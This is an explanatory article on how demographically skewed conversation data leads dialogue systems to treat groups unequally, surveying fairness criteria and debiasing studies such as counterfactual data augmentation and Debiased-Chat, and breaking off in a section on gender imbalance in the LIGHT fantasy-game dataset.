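# Training Dialogue Systems to Give Equitable Responses from Demographically Biased Data

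## How conversation data lead a dialogue system to treat groups differently

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in everyday language, by text or speech. Examples include voice assistants, customer-service bots and general assistants such as ChatGPT. Most learn to converse from records of what people have written to one another and, in newer systems, from people's judgments of the system's own replies. Some groups appear in these records less often than others, and people write differently about some groups, or to them. A system can learn both patterns even if no one intends it to. The aim of equitable dialogue is to treat groups fairly, which is difficult when the system learns from unfair data.

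### Kinds of system and stages of training

An open-ended chat system talks about anything, mostly for entertainment, while a task-oriented system helps a user do one specific thing, such as booking a flight. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, describe the classic task-oriented design, in which the program keeps a form with blanks, called slots, for the origin, destination and departure time. It asks questions until every slot has a value, then searches a database. A general assistant handles both kinds of conversation and much else, from debugging code to health advice. *Spoken Conversational Agents with Large Language Models* (2025) names merging chat and task-oriented systems as a direction for future work, and general assistants already partly do this.

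Whatever its purpose, the system responds to a dialogue context. This includes the earlier turns of the conversation and any other information the system has, which may be an image, a persona to play, or stored facts about the user such as a first name.

A dialogue system first learns to imitate people. Given the context from a real conversation, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word the person wrote. Chatbots of the late 2010s often had no further training and learned only from a few million social media exchanges. Large language models start the same way, but on a much wider range of text. Because this stage trains the model to reproduce what people wrote, it reinforces bad habits as much as equally common good ones.

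The next stage is fine-tuning, in which developers continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, often written to show how an assistant should follow an instruction. Developers then train the model on preferences. People compare responses and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred responses, usually with a reward model, a second model that predicts people's choices. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as products of this whole sequence and notes that harmful bias can enter at any point in it. Imitation brings in the habits of whoever wrote the conversations, fine-tuning adds the habits of the people who wrote or selected the examples, and preference training adds the tastes of the raters.

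### The person spoken about and the user

A dialogue system can treat two people unfairly in a conversation. One is the person being discussed. In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019) gave a chatbot a message saying that "he" has a cute laugh and smile, and the chatbot called him the sweetest. When they changed only "he" to "she", it replied, "She cute but she is also kinda evil." The woman being discussed takes no part in the conversation and will probably never see it.

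The other is the user. Eloundou and colleagues illustrate this case with Mary and John, who send an assistant the same request for career advice. The assistant advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Neither answer looks wrong by itself, and Mary cannot see John's, so the unfairness shows only when someone compares the two. Comparing many such pairs is better, because an assistant may answer the same request differently each time.

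A single exchange can involve both a user and a person spoken about. In another example from Eloundou and colleagues, Lakisha asks an assistant for help with a reference letter for Emily. The system can treat Lakisha unfairly as its user or Emily unfairly as the subject of the letter. The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as gender, race or religion, across which one compares treatment. It reaches the system through cues in the context, which can be a pronoun or a photograph for the person spoken about, and a name, a dialect or an explicit statement for the user.

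### Skewed proportions and skewed replies

Skewed proportions in a corpus can mislead a model even when every dialogue is fair. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 dialogues about doctors, 800 about men and 200 about women, and every dialogue uses the right pronouns. A model that ignores context and always writes "he" is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about every woman.

A model can arrive at this policy if it has not learned to use the cues to gender in the context. The best it can then do by imitation is to give "he" a probability of 80%, the share in the data. Software that picks the most likely word at each step will write "he" 100% of the time. Drawing words at random according to their probabilities reduces this effect but lowers the total score. The last row of the table assumes a model that uses the cues and is wrong in one case out of twenty.

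| Policy for choosing the pronoun | Right overall, 800 men and 200 women | Right overall, 500 men and 500 women | Wrong about men | Wrong about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 80% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| "He" four times in five, at random | 68% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Follows the cues in the context | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |

Balancing the corpus helps because the model then gains more by following the cues. With 800 dialogues about men and 200 about women, following the cues beats always choosing "he" by 15 percentage points, compared with 45 when the numbers are equal. But if balancing requires discarding dialogues, only 400 of the original 1,000 remain, 200 about men and 200 about women. In *Learning to Generate Equitable Text in Dialogue from Biased Training Data*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2023) give theoretical reasons why such rebalancing can leave a model worse off. They also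 argue that bias in many real corpora is of this kind, an "aggregate property", because people who know enough of the context usually describe one another correctly.

Imitating the corpus is reasonable for pronouns but much less safe for politeness. A corpus might contain 500 dialogues about male doctors and 500 about female doctors, with the same opening messages in both halves, but have rude replies in 50 of the dialogues about men and 100 of those about women. Both groups are equally represented, but people respond to them differently in otherwise identical contexts. A model that imitates this corpus faithfully will be rude about male doctors 10% of the time and about female doctors 20% of the time.

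Balancing the number of dialogues about each group would not correct this difference. If a corpus had 800 dialogues about men and 200 about women, with the same rates of rudeness, it would contain 80 rude replies about men and 40 about women. Cutting the dialogues about men to 200 would leave 20 rude replies about men, but the rates would still be 10% for men and 20% for women. Collecting more conversations like these would only make the model reproduce the two rates more exactly. Correcting the difference requires changing the replies themselves or which group they are paired with. For example, adding a copy of every dialogue in the balanced corpus with the gendered words swapped would make 15% of replies rude for both groups. This would lower the rate for women but raise it for men, leaving the overall rate unchanged.

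Skewed replies are easy to find in real conversation. For *RtGender*, Voigt, Jurgens and colleagues collected more than 25 million comments addressed to people of known gender on Facebook, Reddit, a fitness site and the TED lectures site. Responses to women were more emotive and more often about the woman herself than about what she had said. Some were crude remarks on looks, but the researchers think the larger problem lies in small differences that nobody would notice in a single comment. *Invisible Women in Digital Diplomacy* (2023) found that replies on Twitter to women ambassadors scored at least 3.1% higher for dominant language than replies to men. A model that trains on millions of replies can pick up a difference this small, even though no human reader would spot it in one reply.

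### Three ways to define equal treatment

The basic idea, as Sicilia and Alikhani put it, is that the system should use language in the same way whatever the protected attribute. What this requires depends on what counts as "the same way". *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) sorts most definitions of fairness into group, individual, causal and counterfactual ones, and remarks that each is reasonable. Work on dialogue relies mainly on three criteria.

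Parity requires that an average score of the responses, such as the share that are rude or the share with a positive tone, be equal across groups. In the second doctor corpus, the imitating model fails parity of rudeness because 10% of its replies to one group are rude, compared with 20% for the other. Parity concerns only the gap between groups, so a system that is rude to everyone half the time satisfies it.

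For some scores, equal averages across groups are the wrong goal. If the score is how often a reply contains "she", equal averages would require the system to call men "she" as often as women. Accuracy parity avoids this by requiring equal error rates for each group. A model that always writes "he" has an error rate of 0% for men and 100% for women, the largest possible gap. A model that chooses the pronoun at random passes because it is wrong half the time for both groups, so an equity score means little without a measure of quality.

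The counterfactual test changes only the cue to identity, such as a name or pronoun, and compares the responses. It can reveal differences that cancel out in an average. For example, a system that is colder about female doctors than male ones, but warmer about female nurses, could show no overall difference while failing on every pair. The test also keeps the topic the same within each pair. Voigt and colleagues point out that women's TED talks are more often on gendered topics, so a difference in the average comments may be due to the topic. However, real groups also differ in what they ask and how they write, and the test doesn't cover those differences because it only swaps the cue inside a fixed message.

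### Where equal answers are wrong answers

All three criteria assume that the attribute should make no difference, or a known one. Suppose two users ask an assistant what to take for a sore back, and one adds that she is 25 weeks pregnant. Ibuprofen is an ordinary suggestion for the other user but a mistake for her. *Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAIDs)*, an October 2020 safety notice from the US drug regulator, the FDA, advised against ibuprofen and related painkillers from 20 weeks of pregnancy unless a health professional recommends them, because they can harm the baby's kidneys. An assistant that suggested ibuprofen to both users would pass a counterfactual test but endanger the pregnant user's baby.

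*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) tested six current assistants with questions about quitting smoking. When asked about quitting while pregnant, the assistants named prescription drugs in 62% to 90% of replies, about as often as for other questions, although US guidance does not recommend those drugs in pregnancy. The automatic count could not distinguish recommendations from warnings. The paper's rule, "Vary the wrapping, not the contents", applies only where the medical guidance for two users is the same. Teenagers are a harder case. The assistants mentioned the drugs to them far less often than to adults, and the drugs are not recommended for minors. But a reply can treat a sixteen-year-old differently and still inform her, by naming a medicine and explaining why it is not the first choice at her age.

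In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 count any difference between groups as a fault. A model could pass these benchmarks by ignoring group membership, but it would then give wrong answers to questions such as whom the US military draft applies to. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to identical treatment because it is simpler. Their method, which has models decide whether a difference matters before answering, scored best in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. At least part of the failure therefore comes from how the question is put to the model, and a fairness criterion needs to specify which differences matter before anyone trains a model to meet it.

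### Success, quality and satisfaction

Whether making a dialogue system more equitable reduces its performance depends on how performance is measured. Three measures are in common use. One is task success, which is how often the dialogue achieves its purpose, such as booking the right flight or putting the right event on the calendar. A finer version counts how many slots, or pieces of requested information, the system fills correctly. If a user asks for a meeting with Chris at 10:30 in room 104 and the system enters 11:30, one of the three slots is wrong. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) criticizes work on task-oriented systems for mostly putting task completion ahead of the user's point of view.

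Open-ended chat has no task to complete, so researchers measure response quality instead. Some compute how much a reply overlaps with what a person wrote in the same context, or how varied its wording is. Others ask human raters or another language model to score accuracy and clarity. If the human replies are skewed, the overlap measure favours a system that copies the skew, so a fairer system can score lower just because it is fairer.

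User satisfaction is how users themselves rate responses or choose between them. When real users are hard to find, researchers use outside raters or simulated users instead. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) stresses that satisfaction depends on people's needs and preferences as well as on whether a response is correct and coherent. It uses people's own reports as the standard for detecting dissatisfaction in their follow-up messages.

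User satisfaction and task success can be unrelated. In *GAUGE*, a study from Amazon, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations without knowing their outcomes. The customer's task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations the panel found satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating did not predict success. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a closer link in voice systems, with a correlation of 0.87 between task steps completed and user satisfaction, though one system completed more steps than another and satisfied its users less. Part of the discrepancy may come from who did the rating, since a user trying to make a booking has more reason than a transcript reader to notice that it failed. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which used simulated users, found both completed tasks that left users unhappy and failed tasks that users thought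 were complete.

The quality of a reply can also depend on who receives it, which complicates equity. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored real conversations twice, once in isolation and once taking into account what the user had disclosed earlier about illnesses and medicines. About a quarter of the conversations that looked low-risk in isolation were high-risk for the person who asked, and the second scoring showed differences between demographic groups that the first had not. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes two pieces of advice that scored 5 out of 7 for a generic user but only 2 or 3 for a specific user.

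An overall success rate can hide differences between groups. A system that succeeds for 90% of 800 men and 50% of 200 women has an overall success rate of 82%. Even equal rates would not measure how people feel about their treatment. Laban, Hough and colleagues point out in *Bias and Fairness in Conversational User Interfaces* that users may feel dismissed or judged by a system whose responses are equivalent across groups.

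## Chatbots trained on Twitter and equal replies to swapped words

Liu and colleagues trained two chatbots to compare their replies about different groups, including the one that called a woman "kinda evil". They circulated the study in 2019 and presented it at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in December 2020. Both chatbots are far smaller than current assistants, but the study gave researchers a formal definition of fairness in dialogue, a statistical test for it and two methods for training chatbots to be fairer.

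Both chatbots learned from about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges, each a message and a reply. One chatbot, a generative model, writes its reply word by word. The other, a retrieval model, compares the message with a store of 500,000 utterances from the training data and returns the best match.

### Parallel contexts and a test of averages

Two contexts are parallel if they are the same except for the words that point to a group, as when "she" replaces "he". Take all the contexts about group A, with their usual frequencies, and call this distribution $T_A$. Swapping the group words in each one gives a mirror distribution, $T_B$. Let $D(C)$ be the reply of the dialogue model $D$ to context $C$, and let $M$ turn a reply into a number, for example 1 if it is offensive and 0 if it is not. The model is fair to A and B on this measure if the two averages are equal:

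$$\mathbb{E}_{C_A\sim T_A}[M(D(C_A))]=\mathbb{E}_{C_B\sim T_B}[M(D(C_B))]$$

This test measures parity on the kind of matched pairs that a counterfactual test uses. It compares averages, so differences in opposite directions can still cancel out across pairs.

To build the pairs, Liu and colleagues took messages from a second Twitter collection and replaced every word that appeared on one of two lists. The gender list has pairs such as "he/she", "dad/mom" and "hero/heroine". The race list pairs standard English with words that the researchers took to be African American English, such as "this/dis", "the/da" and "very good/supafly". They made 300,000 pairs for gender and 300,000 for race, then applied a Z-test:

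$$Z=\frac{\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{S_A^2/n+S_B^2/n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the average scores for the two groups, $S_A^2$ and $S_B^2$ are the variances, and $n$ is the number of pairs. If the model were fair, Z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time, and the researchers reject fairness when it does. The generative model gave offensive replies to 36.763% of male contexts and 40.098% of female ones. The gap is 3.335 percentage points and the denominator of Z is about 0.1255 points, so Z is −26.6. With this many pairs, a gap of a quarter of a point would be significant, so the size of a gap matters more than whether it passes the test.

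The study measures replies in four ways. Diversity is the number of different words and different two-word sequences, each as a share of all the words in the replies. A classifier from earlier work on safe dialogue detects offensive replies. Vader, a public tool, scores sentiment from −1 to 1, and the study counts only scores above 0.8 or below −0.8 because Vader is unreliable on short texts. The fourth measure counts words from fixed lists of career and family words for gender, and of pleasant and unpleasant words for race.

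| Measure | Generative, male / female | Retrieval, male / female | Generative, standard / African American English words | Retrieval, standard / African American English words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 36.8% / 40.1% | 21.1% / 23.8% | 26.1% / 27.1% | 12.4% / 16.4% |
| Positive replies | 2.6% / 2.5% | 11.7% / 10.9% | 2.5% / 2.1% | 10.7% / 9.7% |
| Negative replies | 0.71% / 1.15% | 1.86% / 1.96% | 0.39% / 0.47% | 1.38% / 1.54% |
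| Diversity | 0.193% / 0.190% | 3.18% / 2.42% | 0.232% / 0.221% | 4.93% / 4.30% |

Every gap in the table disadvantages women or contexts with African American English words. The word counts follow the same pattern. The generative model used 2.2 family words per 100 replies to male contexts and 3.5 per 100 to female ones. It used slightly more career words for men, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest relative gap was in unpleasant words, which were 66% more frequent when the message contained words from the African American English list.

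### Copying each dialogue with the words swapped

Liu and colleagues tried their two training methods only on the generative model. They thought the retrieval model would be easy to correct by deleting biased replies from its store. Deletion would remove insults, but many replies are unfair only because of whom the model gives them to. Even with a store of harmless replies, the model could still give compliments only to men.

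The first was counterfactual data augmentation, or CDA. *It's All in the Name* (2019) traces CDA to 2018 work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. If the training text contains "the woman cleaned the kitchen", CDA keeps it and adds "the man cleaned the kitchen". For dialogue, the procedure copies each exchange that contains a listed word and swaps the listed words in the copy, in both the message and the reply. This increased Liu and colleagues' training set from 2.58 million exchanges to 4.20 million. *Queens are Powerful too* (2019) applied CDA to the dialogues of a fantasy game.

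As in the earlier example of the doctors, adding swapped copies evens out skewed replies, but the rate both groups end up with depends on the proportions in the data. If a dataset has 800 dialogues about men, 80 of them with rude replies, and 200 about women, 40 of them with rude replies, CDA produces 1,000 dialogues about each group, 120 of them with rude replies. A model that imitated this corpus perfectly would be rude 12% of the time for both groups, which is closer to the men's original 10% than to the women's 20%. CDA doesn't require anyone to judge which replies are bad, so it removes none of them.

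For gender, the gap in offensive replies shrank from 3.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and the gap in family words almost disappeared. But the gap in positive replies grew from 3.4% to 10.1% of the male rate. In absolute terms it grew less sharply, from 0.09 to 0.19 points, because positive replies became rarer for both genders. For race, no gap remained significant, but negative replies rose from 0.39% and 0.47% for the two groups to about 0.63% for both.

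The word list is one likely reason CDA did not produce equal treatment. English "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", but the gender list pairs it only with "his" and has no entry for "him". A message with "get with her" therefore becomes "get with his", while "he said I should call him" becomes "she said I should call him". As a result, the two halves of the training data do not match exactly except for gender, and neither do the test contexts, which come from the same list. *It's All in the Name* describes an older fix, which uses parts of speech to turn "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of him". It also leaves a pronoun unchanged if it refers to a named person, so that Elizabeth does not become a "he".

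Even a grammatical swap can produce a sentence that makes no sense. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about hot flashes in menopause, which swapping turns into a statement about a man. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, add that a dictionary misses bias in words it doesn't list. They replace the dictionary with a model that learns to write the swapped sentence.

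Researchers still use CDA and are trying to fix its flaws. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that plain swapping harms a model's general language ability because the swapped text differs from the text the model originally learned from. Their version swaps the words, has a larger model rephrase the result with more context, and discards the sentences whose meaning the model being trained is least certain about. On five small models, it reduced stereotyping and preserved language ability better than plain CDA.

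### Making "he" and "she" the same word

Liu and colleagues' second method, word embedding regularization, changes the training objective and leaves the data alone. In their generative model each word is a list of 300 numbers, its embedding. The method adds a penalty for the distance between the embeddings of paired words:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=L_{\text{ori}}+k\sum_{(w,w')\in W}\lVert e_w-e_{w'}\rVert_2$$

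$L_{\text{ori}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model predicts the human reply well. $W$ is the list of word pairs, $e_w$ is the embedding of word $w$, and $k$, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls how much the distance counts. Training now pulls the embedding of "he" towards that of "she", and the embedding of "dad" towards that of "mom".

After this training, the offence rate was 22.98% for both male and female contexts. Both also had 1.821% positive replies, 0.084% negative replies and matching word counts. The race figures were almost as close, with offence rates of 17.99% and 18.03%.

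Such exact agreement is a sign that the model no longer distinguishes the swapped words. Once "he" and "she" have the same embedding, a message about a man and its swapped copy enter the network as the same numbers and get the same reply. The two replies therefore score equally on any measure of the replies alone, even if they are rude or nonsensical. The model can still write both "he" and "she", but the pronoun in the message no longer affects which one it writes. In a later comparison, a model trained this way answered a message about a sick boy with "I don't think she is", and gave the same answer to a message about a girl. The model passes parity and the counterfactual test but fails accuracy parity, because it gets the girl's pronoun right and the boy's wrong.

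Liu and colleagues warn that the method may make replies less diverse, and they describe a possible trade-off between fairness and performance. Their table of results after debiasing omits diversity, but the later comparison, from their next project, includes it. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 2.90% to 1.91% on Twitter data but rose from 0.51% to 0.83% on Reddit data. CDA reduced the share further on Twitter, to 1.28%, and also reduced it on Reddit. Unlike the loss of the pronoun, which follows from the method itself, the loss of variety therefore depends on the data.

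### Debiased-Chat

In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) distinguish unbiased gender features, such as "actress" for a woman, from biased ones, such as calling a woman jealous when the reply to the same message about a man compliments him. Their system, Debiased-Chat, is meant to produce the first kind and avoid the second. It addresses only the gender of the person being discussed.

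To get examples of fair gendered language, the researchers first took the Twitter utterances with words for only one gender and removed any that were offensive, were strongly positive or negative, or contained career or family words. This left 288,255 utterances, and the same procedure on Reddit data left 57,598.

They then trained a network to split each utterance into two parts. An encoder turns the utterance into numbers, which two small networks sort into a gender part $f^{(u)}$ and a "semantic" part $f^{(s)}$ for everything else. A decoder must rebuild the utterance from both parts, so nothing can simply disappear. Two classifiers, called discriminators, try to predict the gender, one from each part. If $g$ is the true gender and $p$ a predicted probability, the losses for the two predictions are

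$$L_1=-\log p^{(u)}_g \qquad L_2=p^{(s)}_0\log p^{(s)}_0+p^{(s)}_1\log p^{(s)}_1$$

$L_1$ is low when the gender part reveals the gender. $L_2$ is lowest, at about −0.69, when the prediction from the semantic part is an even 50/50, and rises to 0 when it is certain. (The published formula for $L_2$ has the opposite sign, which would reward certainty. The researchers' own explanation shows that they meant the version here.) Two more discriminators predict the other words of the utterance, and their losses push this content into the semantic part. The full loss is

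$$L_{\text{det}}=L_{\text{rec}}+10L_1+L_2+L_3+3L_4$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures errors in rebuilding the utterance and $L_3$ and $L_4$ concern the word content. Training alternates. The discriminator on the semantic part learns to find any trace of gender, and then the splitting network learns to hide it. This contest is what "adversarial" means in the paper's title.

The splitting network can then be used to evaluate the chatbot's replies. Since it learned only from filtered text, it should treat insults as ordinary content and put them in the semantic part. If the chatbot insults women more often than men, a discriminator can guess the gender from the insults, which increases the chatbot's loss. This loss is $L_{\text{MLE}}+L_1+L_2$, where $L_{\text{MLE}}$ rewards imitation of the human reply and the other two terms apply the formulas above to the chatbot's own replies. Training also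 includes messages without gender words so that the chatbot keeps its general ability. The loss does not penalise insults as such, so a chatbot that insults both genders equally can still have a low loss.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the result with the original model and the two older methods, using 30,000 parallel pairs from each of the two sources. BLEU-1 measures single-word overlap with the human reply, and variety is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

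| Model | Twitter: offensive, male / female | Twitter: BLEU-1 | Twitter: variety | Reddit: offensive, male / female | Reddit: BLEU-1 | Reddit: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% / 22.3% | 7.40% | 2.90% | 21.3% / 27.3% | 11.92% | 0.51% |
| CDA | 30.8% / 32.1% | 7.15% | 1.28% | 38.3% / 52.9% | 11.39% | 0.30% |
| Embedding regularization | 24.1% / 24.1% | 6.90% | 1.91% | 48.1% / 48.1% | 12.04% | 0.83% |
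| Debiased-Chat | 12.8% / 13.3% | 7.65% | 3.46% | 17.4% / 17.8% | 12.79% | 0.92% |

Debiased-Chat is the only method that made offensive replies rarer for both genders on both datasets, and its replies were also the most varied. On Reddit, CDA nearly doubled the rate of offensive replies for women and widened the gap between genders from 6 points to almost 15.

Training continues until the chatbot passes a fairness test of the same type as the final evaluation, so good scores on that evaluation are partly a result of the training procedure. The quality measures are automatic, with no human ratings, and BLEU rewards similarity to the human replies that caused the bias. On Twitter, the gap between the genders narrowed as positive replies became rarer for both, with those about men falling from 12.2% to 3.3% and those about women from 4.6% to 2.9%.

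The original model's results are also surprising. It has the same architecture as the generative model in *Does Gender Matter?* and was trained on the same Twitter corpus, yet its offence rates are about half as high. Its gap in positive replies is 62% of the male rate, compared with 3.4% in the earlier study. If two such similar models can differ this much, the increase in the gap from 3.4% to 10.1% with CDA in the earlier study may be mostly noise.

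The splitting network left some gender information in the semantic part. A simple classifier could still identify the gender from it 68% of the time on Twitter and 60% on Reddit. The researchers call this slightly better than guessing, though that understates the Twitter result. Some of the remaining gender information may be harmless, because people discuss men and women in connection with different topics even in polite text.

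The harder problem is deciding which gender information is legitimate. In practice, whatever the filters miss counts as legitimate. For the message about a sick child, Debiased-Chat replied "He is a very handsome man" about the boy, and about the girl it repeated that she is a beautiful woman. The researchers present these replies as successes because they define "handsome" and "beautiful" as unbiased features. But the replies ignore the illness and comment on the child's looks, which a list of insults and career words cannot detect. This is close to the habit that Voigt and colleagues found in real replies to women.

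### Whom the swapped words describe

Liu and colleagues conclude from their gender results that women "receive" more offensive replies. In most of the test contexts, however, the woman is the person spoken about, and the reply goes to someone else. Changing "my husband" to "my wife", another swap on the same list, changes the spouse's gender and may also change what the system infers about the user. "Sir" and "madam" usually refer to whoever reads the message. The single average over 300,000 pairs combines all of these cases.

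*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a later audit of language models that rank emergency patients by urgency, changes the patient's gender and first name together in its main test. It then separates the two cues by repeating the test with only the gender changed and with only the name changed. The audit leaves out 22 cases, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints, in which a swap would make no medical sense.

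Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, tested directly how a chatbot's replies vary with the user's name. They had two copies of the chatbot BlenderBot talk to each other, and one copy always opened by giving its name. The other copy's comments on the name varied with the race it suggested. Of the first replies containing "real name", 96% answered a name associated with Black people. Word pairs don't suit names, since there is no reason to match Danielle with Josh rather than Russel. The researchers therefore used a variant of CDA that replaces each name with a random one. They measured the remaining bias by how much better than chance a classifier could guess the name's gender from the rest of the conversation. This advantage fell from 1.40 points to 0.15. Human judges liked the new model about as much as the old one and found it about as human. The benefit was mostly limited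 to names, though. When the first speaker stated its gender, as in "I am a petite woman", the classifier's advantage only fell from 2.92 points to 2.32.

In the race test of *Does Gender Matter?*, the swapped words are cues to who the user is, since "dis music" reveals something about the person who wrote it. In a footnote, the study defines "white people" as people who use standard English. Such spellings have a basis in speech. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) checked 31 Twitter spellings that reflect African American pronunciation, including "dey" for "they", and found that 30 of them were associated with the dialect in its model of tweets.

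But African American English differs from standard English in grammar as well as spelling, as De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*. "He be walking to school" means that he habitually walks to school, and "she fun" leaves out a form of "to be" that standard English requires. The race list contains little of this grammar. Many of its entries are slang that people of any race might use, such as "chill", "kicks" and "yup". Others are everyday words with a second meaning, such as "ice" for jewelry, so a literal replacement would turn "ice cream" into "jewelry cream".

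The crude list could make the measured gap either too large or too small. Slang may attract ruder replies on Twitter whoever writes it, which would exaggerate the effect of race. The word lists also overlap. "Sick", "ill" and "mad" are on both the African American English list and the unpleasant list, while "friend" and "rich" are on both the standard English list and the pleasant list. A chatbot that just echoed the message would therefore seem more unpleasant to speakers of African American English, and the study's largest racial gap was in unpleasant words. The scoring tools may also be biased. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found bias against African American English in most of the tools tested, so a reply could count as offensive or negative just for using the dialect.

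De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which inserting dialect features by rule lowered models' scores on reasoning tests much less than rewrites by people did. Swapping words may therefore miss part of the disadvantage that real speakers face. CDA left no significant racial gap, but this only means that the listed words stopped affecting the average scores. It doesn't show how well a system serves people who speak the dialect.

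### From pairs to many groups

Swapping words compares two groups, but most protected attributes have more than two. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, put nearly 600 identity descriptions into sentences such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother" and studied how the style of the reply changed. When the speaker was introduced as a woman who was hard of hearing or as an autistic father, BlenderBot 2.0 replied that it was sorry to hear that. These replies contain nothing offensive, so the measures in *Does Gender Matter?* might not have detected them.

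The researchers then trained the chatbots to vary their style less from one description to another. This cut their measure of bias by 24% for BlenderBot and 13% for DialoGPT, an older chatbot trained on Reddit. In BlenderBot, the differences in sympathy, curiosity and confusion fell by more than half, but the differences in hateful style grew, and the chatbot more often repeated the user's sentence. The researchers acknowledge that a different style may be appropriate for some descriptions. For example, sympathy is a reasonable response to someone who has just lost a job.

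Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *More than Minorities and Majorities*, extended the pair methods by making versions of each test sentence for several groups. They collected biased sentences from Reddit about race, religion, age, gender and sexual orientation, and recorded DialoGPT's perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. A claim that Asians are more likely to commit violent crimes had a perplexity of 29, compared with 160 for the same claim about Black people and 197 for white people. A test that compared only the Black and white versions would have missed the lowest of the three scores.

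The Z-test compares only two averages, so Zhao and colleagues replaced it with analysis of variance. Its F-statistic divides the variation between the groups' averages by the variation within the groups, and is close to 1 when the groups differ only by chance. They adapted the training methods as follows:

- One form of data augmentation copies each sentence for every other group, so that a sentence about one of four religions yields three more. Another swaps the stereotype and keeps the group, for instance by replacing "violent" with "peaceful".
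- Language model debiasing penalises the model if it gives the groups' names unequal probabilities in a biased sentence. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, from those probabilities to an even split.
- Attribute distance debiasing adds up $|\cos(t_i,a)-\cos(t_j,a)|$ over pairs of groups, where $t_i$ and $t_j$ represent the groups' names, $a$ is a negative word, and the cosine measures how closely two representations align. "Christian" and "Jew" must be equally close to "greedy", but they need not become the same word, which avoids the main defect of Liu and colleagues' regularization.

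Most methods lowered F on most attributes. Attribute distance debiasing, for example, lowered it from 2.46 to 0.02 for gender. These improvements are hard to interpret because the original model's scores were already low. To be significant at the 5% level the researchers chose, F has to exceed about 2.6 for four groups or 3.0 for three, and none of the five original scores does. The test is weak here because it doesn't account for every group getting the same sentences, so the large differences between sentences hide the differences between groups. Pairwise comparisons did show clear gaps, especially between Hindus and Buddhists. They also showed that language model debiasing increased the average gap for race and age.

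The stronger evidence comes from groups that were absent from the training. Zhao and colleagues trained models on either two groups or several, then added others to the test, such as Native Hawaiians and American Indians for race. On this test, the original model's F for race was 4.54, well above what chance would explain. Language model debiasing with only two groups raised F to 9.20, so making a model fair to one pair can evidently leave it less fair to other groups. The same method with more groups lowered F to 3.24. Attribute distance debiasing left F almost unchanged at 4.61 with two groups and lowered it to 0.98 with more.

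To check whether debiasing hurt performance, the researchers tested how well the models kept track of what users asked a booking system for. The original model was 94.7% accurate, and almost every debiased version stayed within 1.3 points of that. The exception was attribute distance debiasing for age, which cut accuracy to 52.4%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the method was too strong for a bias that was already small.

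## A fantasy-game chatbot with too few women in its data

Liu and colleagues' matched messages about gender all mention a man or a woman, so they can't be used to test whom a chatbot brings up unprompted. For example, if a chatbot always answers "the king" when someone in a story asks who rules the land, the test can't detect this because the question contains no gendered word to swap. In *Queens are Powerful too* (published online in 2019 and at a conference in 2020), Emily Dinan, Angela Fan and colleagues at Facebook studied this kind of imbalance. Their criterion was equal use of male and female words.

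The chatbot's data came from LIGHT, a text adventure set in a fantasy world. Pairs of paid online workers wrote all its dialogues, with each worker playing a character such as a farmer or a witch. Every character had a persona, a few sentences of self-description that the worker was supposed to follow.

### Men and women in the game

Dinan and colleagues counted words such as "he", "queen" and "father" in LIGHT and five other collections of conversations.

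| Collection | Gendered words, share of all words | Male words, share of gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 0.94% | 73% |
| Reddit | 1.32% | 70% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.08% | 66% |
| Daily Dialog | 1.02% | 59% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.07% | 53% |
| ConvAI2 | 1.28% | 50% |

ConvAI2 also consists of conversations between paid workers in assigned personas, but it is evenly balanced by gender, so this collection method doesn't by itself produce a male majority. The researchers suspect the male majority comes from the medieval setting, along with the workers' own habits.

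LIGHT had 258 male characters, 159 female ones and 1,460 with no stated gender. The personas mentioned men 1,238 times and women 439 times, partly because female characters often described themselves through a husband, father or king. LIGHT also portrayed women differently from men. The daughter in the game spent most of her time on household chores, while the son was "spoiled and rich" and enjoyed running in the castle.

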